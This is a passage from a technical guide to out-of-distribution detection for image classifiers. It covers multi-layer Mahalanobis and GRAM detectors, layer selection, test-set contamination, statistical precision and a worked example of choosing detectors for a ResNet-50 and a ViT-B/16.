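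The multi-layer Mahalanobis ensemble shows that this is a practical problem. It computes a Mahalanobis score at several layers, each with its own class means and covariance, and combines the scores. The table compares it with the ordinary last-layer score and with GRAM, another multi-layer detector. The upper rows give Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC. The lower rows come from *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) and are for networks trained with clean labels.

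| ID data | Last-layer Mahalanobis | Multi-layer Mahalanobis | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD, CIFAR-10 | 84.20 / 89.72 | 60.43 / 73.90 | 58.66 / 71.73 |
| OpenOOD, CIFAR-100 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 46.31 / 66.00 | 51.66 / 73.36 |
| OpenOOD, ImageNet-200 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 54.32 / 69.27 | 67.67 / 71.19 |
| OpenOOD, ImageNet-1K | 55.44 / 74.25 | 49.67 / 67.52 | 61.70 / 79.71 |
| Label-noise study, CIFAR-10 | 96.07 | 92.57 | 94.45 |
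| Label-noise study, CIFAR-100 with 20 classes | 80.07 | 79.25 | 82.07 |
| Label-noise study, CIFAR-100 with 100 classes | 80.10 | 84.85 | 82.93 |
| Label-noise study, Clothing1M | 87.12 | 95.36 | 91.04 |

On OpenOOD, the ensemble does worse than the last layer in all eight comparisons, and on near-OOD data it falls below chance for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Early layers probably add little on near-OOD data because these images resemble ID images in colour, texture and other simple properties.

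Tuning may also have inflated the ensemble's earlier results. Zhang and colleagues list the 2018 paper that introduced it among those that used test OOD data to choose settings. OpenOOD uses separate validation images for this, so a combination of layers that suits the test images by chance no longer has an advantage.

In the lower rows, the ensemble can also win, by 8 points on Clothing1M, a dataset of clothing photographs from shopping websites. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues chose OOD sets that have little semantic overlap with any of their ID datasets, including digits, textures, satellite images and food. Many of these differ from clothing photographs in simple visual properties, which could favour early layers. However, image content is not the only factor, because the two CIFAR-100 rows use the same images and the ensemble wins only with the 100-class labels.

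The upper and lower rows are not directly comparable. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an MLP-Mixer and a Compact Transformer and report medians over seven OOD sets, while OpenOOD reports averages for a single architecture on each dataset.

### How GRAM uses several layers

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2020) introduced GRAM, which examines which channels respond together within each layer, then combines the results across layers.

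Suppose two channels each respond at one of two image positions. In one image, both respond at the first position, with activations (2, 0) and (2, 0). In another, they respond at different positions, with activations (2, 0) and (0, 2). Average pooling gives the same vector, (1, 1), for both images. The product of the two channels, summed over positions, is 4 for the first image and 0 for the second. GRAM can distinguish the two images because it uses this sum, while a detector that uses only the pooled features can't.

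For each layer, let F be a matrix with one row per channel and one column per image position. GRAM computes

Gᵖ = (Fᵖ (Fᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

for several values of p, with the powers and roots applied to each entry separately. Larger values of p give more weight to the strongest activations. The detector then works as follows:

1. For every class, record the smallest value m and the largest value M of each entry over training images that the network assigns to that class.
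2. For a test image, look up the ranges for its predicted class. An entry v inside its range adds nothing, an entry below it adds (m − v)/|m|, and an entry above it adds (v − M)/|M|.
3. Add up the deviations within each layer, and divide by the average total for held-out ID images at that layer.
4. Add the results across layers. A high total points to OOD.

If an entry ranges from 2 to 10 in training and equals 15 in a test image, it adds 0.5. The division in step 3 prevents a layer with many channels from dominating the total just because it has more entries.

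The full method can need a lot of memory. A layer with 2,048 channels has about 2.1 million distinct entries in its Gram matrix, so storing two limits per entry for each combination of ten values of p and 1,000 classes would take about 42 billion numbers. Storing limits for the row sums instead would take about 41 million. Two programs called GRAM may therefore differ in what they store as well as in which layers they read.

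### The conflicting results for GRAM

On OpenOOD's ResNet-50, GRAM has a near-OOD AUROC of 61.70% and a far-OOD AUROC of 79.71%, far below the 76.02% and 85.23% of plain softmax probability. But across Krumpl and colleagues' 56 ResNet-50s, GRAM had an average rank of 6.54 out of 21, and they describe it as one of the most consistent detectors. The 95% confidence interval for that average, 5.84 to 7.24, implies that GRAM's rank varied between networks with a standard deviation of about 2.7 places, compared with about four for SCALE.

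Differences between the networks are unlikely to explain the conflict. Both studies include a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, with accuracies of 76.18% and 76.19%, so they probably used the same weights. Tuning is also unlikely to explain it, because Krumpl and colleagues list no tunable settings for GRAM.

The OOD datasets differ more, because Krumpl and colleagues add small greyscale images and synthetic images to OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets. These additions could suit a detector that reads early layers.

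Even perfect scores on the extra categories would not be enough. GRAM's AUROC averaged about 89.7% across the 56 networks, 1.7 points below its result on the standard network, so that result was about 91.4%. Combining OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD values with 100% on both extra categories gives an average of only 85.4%. To reach 91.4%, GRAM's near-OOD and far-OOD results must average at least 82.8%, 12 points above OpenOOD's average of 70.7%. Weighting the eight datasets equally, instead of the four categories, makes the gap slightly larger.

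This leaves the implementation as the most likely cause. Krumpl and colleagues ran their tests in a modified copy of OpenOOD, published by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, because its version of GRAM follows the official implementation and uses intermediate layers. Neither Krumpl and colleagues' paper nor OpenOOD's lists the layers that its version reads, so it's unclear from the papers which difference in the code matters. Running both versions on the same checkpoint and images would show whether the implementation is the cause.

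The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence for this explanation. GRAM reaches 94.45% in the label-noise study, compared with 58.66% and 71.73% on OpenOOD. But the multi-layer Mahalanobis score is also much higher in the label-noise study, at 92.57% compared with 60.43% and 73.90%. Different OOD sets and architectures could therefore account for much of both gaps.

GRAM's good average rank also depends on the two extra categories. Someone who expects mostly near-OOD inputs should compare detectors on near-OOD data alone.

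GRAM has a clear advantage over softmax probability in that it separates OOD images from ID images equally well whether or not the classifier labeled the ID images correctly. Krumpl and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 89.67% against correctly classified ID images and 89.66% against misclassified ones. For the same reason, GRAM can't identify the classifier's mistakes, and its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions was 50.03%. A system that must also catch those mistakes needs a second score, such as softmax probability, which reached 84.75% on that task.

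GRAM also worked fairly well when some training labels were wrong. In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' study, with about 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong because of human error, GRAM's AUROC was 88.6%, compared with 86.7% for last-layer Mahalanobis and 86.3% for nearest neighbours. All three scored above 93% with clean labels. GRAM again worked better than activation shaping on Krumpl and colleagues' four Vision Transformers.

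### Choosing layers for a given network

A small set of candidates is usually enough to find out whether an earlier layer helps:

1. Choose the candidates. In a ResNet, take the output of each of the four stages and the penultimate features. In a Vision Transformer with 12 blocks, take blocks 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the features that enter the classifier. Linear probes on the ID classes can suggest one more candidate, the layer where accuracy stops rising.
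2. Turn each layer's output into a vector. Convolutional layers need pooling over image positions, and average pooling is the simplest choice. For a transformer, try both the class token, which many models use for classification, and the average of the patch tokens. Before the first block, the class token is the same for every image, so in early blocks the patch average may contain more information.
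3. Fit the detector again at every layer. Class means, covariances and stored neighbours from one layer are meaningless at another. Energy, ViM and NCI use W, which only accepts penultimate features, so at earlier layers they need a newly trained linear classifier.
4. Put the scores on a common scale. For each layer, subtract the average score of held-out ID images and divide by their standard deviation.
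5. Compare each layer alone with the last layer before combining any of them.

Step 4 matters because the spread of raw scores grows with the number of channels. If the features were Gaussian, squared Mahalanobis distances would have a standard deviation of about 23 for the 256 channels of ResNet-50's first stage and 64 for the 2,048 channels of its last. A plain sum would therefore give the last stage nearly three times the influence of the first, even if it detected no better.

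Averaging the standardized scores works best when several layers detect the same inputs. Taking the largest score is better when different layers detect different inputs, but it gives ID images more chances to cause a false alarm. If four independent layers each accept 95% of ID images, only about 81% pass all four. Each layer would have to accept about 98.7% to keep the overall rate at 95%. Real layers are not independent, so the final threshold should be set using the combined scores of held-out ID images.

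The images used to choose a layer can bias the choice:

| Selection data | Likely bias |
|---|---|
| ID images only | None towards a particular kind of OOD input, but no direct evidence of detection either |
| Noise and synthetic patterns | Towards early layers that respond to simple visual differences |
| Photographs from another source | Towards layers that recognize the source, such as its lighting or resolution |
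| New classes from the same source as the ID data | Towards layers that separate similar classes, perhaps at the expense of far-OOD inputs |

OpenOOD's 1,763 validation OOD images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of its far-OOD test sets. Zhang and colleagues keep the validation and test classes separate, but a layer chosen with these images may still suit far-OOD inputs better than near-OOD ones.

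A user with several OOD sources can choose the layer using all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each source has been left out once. If the chosen layer changes each time, or rarely beats the penultimate features on the source left out, the penultimate features are the safer choice.

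## Testing a detector on the model that will be deployed

Validation images can settle which layer to read, where to clip and how large a subspace to use, as well as which detector to choose. The final test is fair only if all these choices come first. This order keeps the two stages apart:

1. **Fix the checkpoint and preprocessing.** Store the exact weights, resizing, cropping and colour normalization, and reproduce the published ID accuracy before computing any score. Save ID and OOD images in the same format and range of sizes. Zhang and colleagues exclude two older OOD sets because resizing left artefacts that made detection trivial.
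2. **Record the training history.** The pretraining data, the recipe and the fine-tuning learning rate all affect which detectors are worth trying.
3. **Choose four or five candidates from different families.** Include softmax probability as a baseline, at least one distance-based score and, if the features are nonnegative, an activation-shaping method. Check speed too, because Zhang and colleagues found that some detectors, including nearest neighbours and ASH, can be orders of magnitude slower than the simplest scores.
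4. **Divide the data.** Keep separate ID images for fitting, validation and testing. Take the validation and test OOD images from different classes and, if possible, different sources.
5. **Tune on the validation images.** Write down the rule for picking the winner before looking at any results.
6. **Freeze the detector and its threshold.** Set the threshold on held-out ID images from the place where the system will run.
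7. **Test once.** Report the shares of ID and OOD images that the frozen threshold accepts, along with AUROC.

Benchmarks usually compute FPR95 with a threshold taken from the test ID images, which a deployed system cannot do. If a threshold is set to accept 95% of 1,000 ID images, the share of new ID images it accepts will typically be within 1.4 points of 95%.

A larger error can come from ID images that look different after deployment. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of known classes to the ImageNet ID test data, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors.

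### Why validation and test classes must differ

OpenOOD v1.5 keeps its OOD validation and test classes separate. It tunes its ImageNet detectors on 5,000 ID images and tests them on another 45,000. For CIFAR, it tunes on 1,000 ID images and 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet. It then tests the setting with the best validation AUROC.

Tuning on the test images inflates results in two ways. First, some settings score well by chance. Suppose 20 settings of a detector all have a true FPR95 of 20%, and each is measured on its own sample of 500 OOD images. The best will appear to have an FPR95 of about 16.7%. The effect is smaller when the settings share the same images, because their errors are then similar.

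The second problem is that a setting may suit only the kind of data used to choose it. A clipping percentile chosen on the test textures may also work well on new photographs of textures, but not on unfamiliar animals. Testing on new images of the same classes would reveal the first problem but not the second, so the classes used to choose the setting and those used to test it have to differ.

### ID objects in OOD test sets

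Some of the accepted images that are counted as a detector's errors may not be OOD. *In or Out?* reports a visual check of 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet. Some sets included whole classes that overlap with ImageNet's, such as "hayfield" with "hay". Other images happened to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky.

The last column shows the FPR95 that a perfect detector would have if it accepted 95% of all images with ID objects and rejected everything else.

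| OOD test set | Images with ID objects | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% |

A detector can get below these values only by rejecting too many images that contain known objects, so better networks can look worse. In one example from *In or Out?*, a Vision Transformer recognized a pole beside an empty desert road and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 did not recognize the pole and rejected the image, which counted as correct.

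Contamination also hides differences between detectors. Removing the ID images from the Species sample lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 points with softmax probability and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points.

NINCO's creators inspected all 5,879 of its images themselves and removed any that showed an ID object or were unclear. They also released 2,715 OOD images that remained after they cleaned samples from eleven older test sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-OOD, another possible test set, as manually curated. Anyone who tunes on one of these sets should check that its classes and images don't also appear in another set used for testing.

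A practical way to check a home-made test set for contamination is to look through the OOD images that the detector scores as most familiar, where contamination is likely to be concentrated. This should be done for every candidate detector, because cleaning only one detector's errors would favour that detector.

### Black, white and noisy images

NINCO comes with the 17 sets of synthetic images described earlier, each containing 400 images. *In or Out?* recommends reporting how many sets exceed the 10% failure limit separately from the average, because a detector could have a good average and still accept every black frame from a covered or broken camera.

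Detectors that did well on natural photographs often failed here. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed on several sets with at least 21 of the 26 networks. Cosine similarity to the class means failed on several sets with only 7.

Similar-looking tests can give opposite results. On a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis score accepted only 2.8% of images filled with a single random colour, but accepted all the black, white and grey ones. On a Vision Transformer with the same kind of pretraining, Mahalanobis rejected all of these images, while ViM accepted every white image and 46% of the grey ones. A detector passing one of these tests is therefore little evidence that it will pass another, or that a different detector will pass the same one.

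### How precise the result is

If a detector accepts a share p of n OOD images, sampling error gives an approximate 95% interval of

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 500 OOD images and a measured FPR95 of 20%, the margin of error is plus or minus 3.5 points, so the true value could plausibly be between 16.5% and 23.5%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 6,150 images.

Two detectors can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same images, because only the images they disagree on affect the difference in their error rates. Suppose detector A accepts 100 of 500 OOD images and detector B accepts 120, a difference of 4 points. If A alone accepts 20 images and B alone accepts 40, the interval for the difference is 4 ± 3.0 points. If A alone accepts 80 and B alone accepts 100, the interval is 4 ± 5.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

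These formulas treat every image as independent, but images of the same class tend to succeed or fail together. On a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis score had an average FPR95 of 27.5% over NINCO's 64 classes. The FPR95 was zero for several classes and 98% for the Galápagos fur seal, which resembles ImageNet's sea lion. The margin of error is about 1 point if the 5,879 images are treated as independent, but about 7 points if the 64 classes are treated as the sample, which is more relevant to someone who expects new classes. Even the larger margin understates the uncertainty, because NINCO's classes are not a random sample.

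### How many alarms are correct

FPR95 and AUROC do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the workload of the people who check the alarms does. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, 1% of them are OOD, and the detector has an FPR95 of 20%:

- Of the 100 OOD inputs, it flags 80 and misses 20.
- Of the 9,900 ID inputs, it flags 5%, or 495.
- Of the 575 alarms, 80 are correct, or about 14%.

A better detector would barely help at this threshold. Even if it caught all 100 OOD inputs, only 17% of its alarms would be correct, because accepting 95% of ID inputs still produces 495 false alarms. For half the alarms to be correct while the detector still catches 80 OOD inputs, it could flag at most 80 ID inputs, or 0.8% of them. A team with this problem should compare detectors at a threshold that accepts about 99% of ID inputs, where they may rank differently.

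If 10% of inputs were OOD, 64% of the alarms would be correct with the original detector and threshold. Krumpl and colleagues treat the OOD share at deployment as unknown, so the calculation is worth repeating for a plausible low and high share.

### A selection for two checkpoints

Suppose a team needs detectors for two ImageNet classifiers, the plainly trained ResNet-50 with torchvision's v1 weights and the augreg ViT-B/16, which was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The team expects photographs of unfamiliar objects and an occasional black frame from a covered camera.

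| | ResNet-50, v1 | ViT-B/16, augreg |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy to reproduce | 76.2% | 84.5% |
| Candidates besides softmax | SCALE, relative Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours | Maximum logit, Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ |
| Likely winner | SCALE, which had the highest AUROC of these scores on OpenOOD's datasets | Mahalanobis, with a NINCO FPR95 of 31.9%, compared with 58.0% for softmax |
| Measurements on ID images | Sign of the activations, and how much the top tenth's share of activation varies | Feature norms by class, and their correlation with the score |
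| Setting to tune | SCALE's percentile and the number of neighbours | None |

Nearest neighbours is not on the list for the transformer because its FPR95 there was 68.8% in *In or Out?*, worse than softmax probability's.

The team decides in advance to reject any detector that accepts more than 10% of black frames, then choose the remaining detector with the lowest near-OOD FPR95. If the difference between two detectors could be due to chance, the team uses the ID measurements to choose between them. The validation results below are illustrative and assume 500 near-OOD and 500 far-OOD images. All values are percentages of images accepted.

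| Network | Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Black frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Softmax | 66 | 51 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | SCALE | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | Relative Mahalanobis | 64 | 48 | 35 |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours | 72 | 34 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Softmax | 56 | 29 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Maximum logit | 46 | 14 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Mahalanobis | 33 | 12 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Mahalanobis++ | 36 | 13 | 0 |

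For the ResNet-50, the team would choose SCALE. For the transformer, the 3-point gap between the two Mahalanobis scores could be due to chance unless they classify fewer than about 60 of the 500 near-OOD images differently. If the feature norms are steady and uncorrelated with the score, the team would keep the plain Mahalanobis score.

An ID accuracy near 80% would reverse the choice of SCALE for the ResNet-50, because it would mean that the weights come from a newer training recipe. For a ResNet-50 with 80.4% accuracy, *In or Out?* reports an FPR95 on NINCO of 97.4% for ReAct and 72.4% for softmax. The best detector on that model, a softmax over cosine similarities to the class means, had an FPR95 of 62.1%. The choice would also change if SCALE did worse than softmax on near-OOD photographs from the team's own camera. If the team fine-tuned the network on its own classes, it would have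 a new checkpoint and would need to select a detector again.

If the plain Mahalanobis score accepted black frames on the transformer, it would be ruled out, and Mahalanobis++ would replace it provided that Mahalanobis++ rejected them. A strong correlation between distance and feature norm would also favour Mahalanobis++. If both versions accepted black frames, as can happen after fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, the maximum logit would be the safer choice despite its higher near-OOD FPR95.

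The team then runs each winner and the softmax baseline once on NINCO and once on a separate set of its own photographs. The photographs matter more for the transformer, because it may have seen some benchmark classes in pretraining. *In or Out?* found no clear sign that this helped on NINCO, however. ImageNet-O would be a poor test for the ResNet-50, because its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence.

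If SCALE's near-OOD FPR95 rises from 58% on the validation set to 64% on the test set, the team should report 64%. If the team switches detectors in response, the test images have served as validation images, and it needs a new test set.

### Failure symptoms

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy differs from the published value | Wrong weights or preprocessing | Compare the file name, resizing, crop and colour normalization |
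| AUROC is far below 50% | Reversed sign in the code, or activation shaping on signed features | Test the code on softmax probability, then count negative activations |
| AUROC is almost perfect on every OOD set | The detector responds to file format or resizing | Save all images again in the same way |
| The detector flags far more than 5% of new ID images | Threshold set on training images, or changed conditions | Reset it on recent ID images |
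| The detector accepts black or white images | Small feature norms | Compute the score of the zero vector and try Mahalanobis++ |
| Validation results are good but test results are poor | Settings fitted to one OOD source | Tune with one source left out at a time |
| The accepted OOD images contain known objects | Contaminated test set | Clean it and test all candidates again |
| The average is good but a few classes fail completely | OOD classes that closely resemble ID classes | List FPR95 by class and see which ID class the network predicts |

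### Choosing a detector automatically

*MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a method for choosing a detector without running the candidates on labelled test data. It needs the past AUROC of every candidate on a collection of ID and OOD dataset pairs, and short text descriptions of the datasets and detectors. A language model turns the descriptions into vectors, and a second model learns to predict performance from them. For a new pair of datasets, MetaOOD picks the detector with the highest predicted performance.

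With 11 detectors and 24 new dataset pairs, MetaOOD selected better detectors than each of 11 alternatives, including random choice and asking the language model GPT-4o mini, with all p-values below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for 11 comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0045, and only seven comparisons would pass. The comparison with always using the detector with the best past average (p = 0.018) would fail. The 24 pairs also come from only four ID datasets, so they are not fully independent.

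MetaOOD's inputs describe the datasets and detectors but not the classifier, so it would select the same detector for the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/16 above. The user must also describe the expected OOD inputs, and the 11 candidates include no activation-shaping method. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well if the past datasets are few or unlike the new ones. MetaOOD could provide a candidate for step 3, but the later steps would still be necessary.
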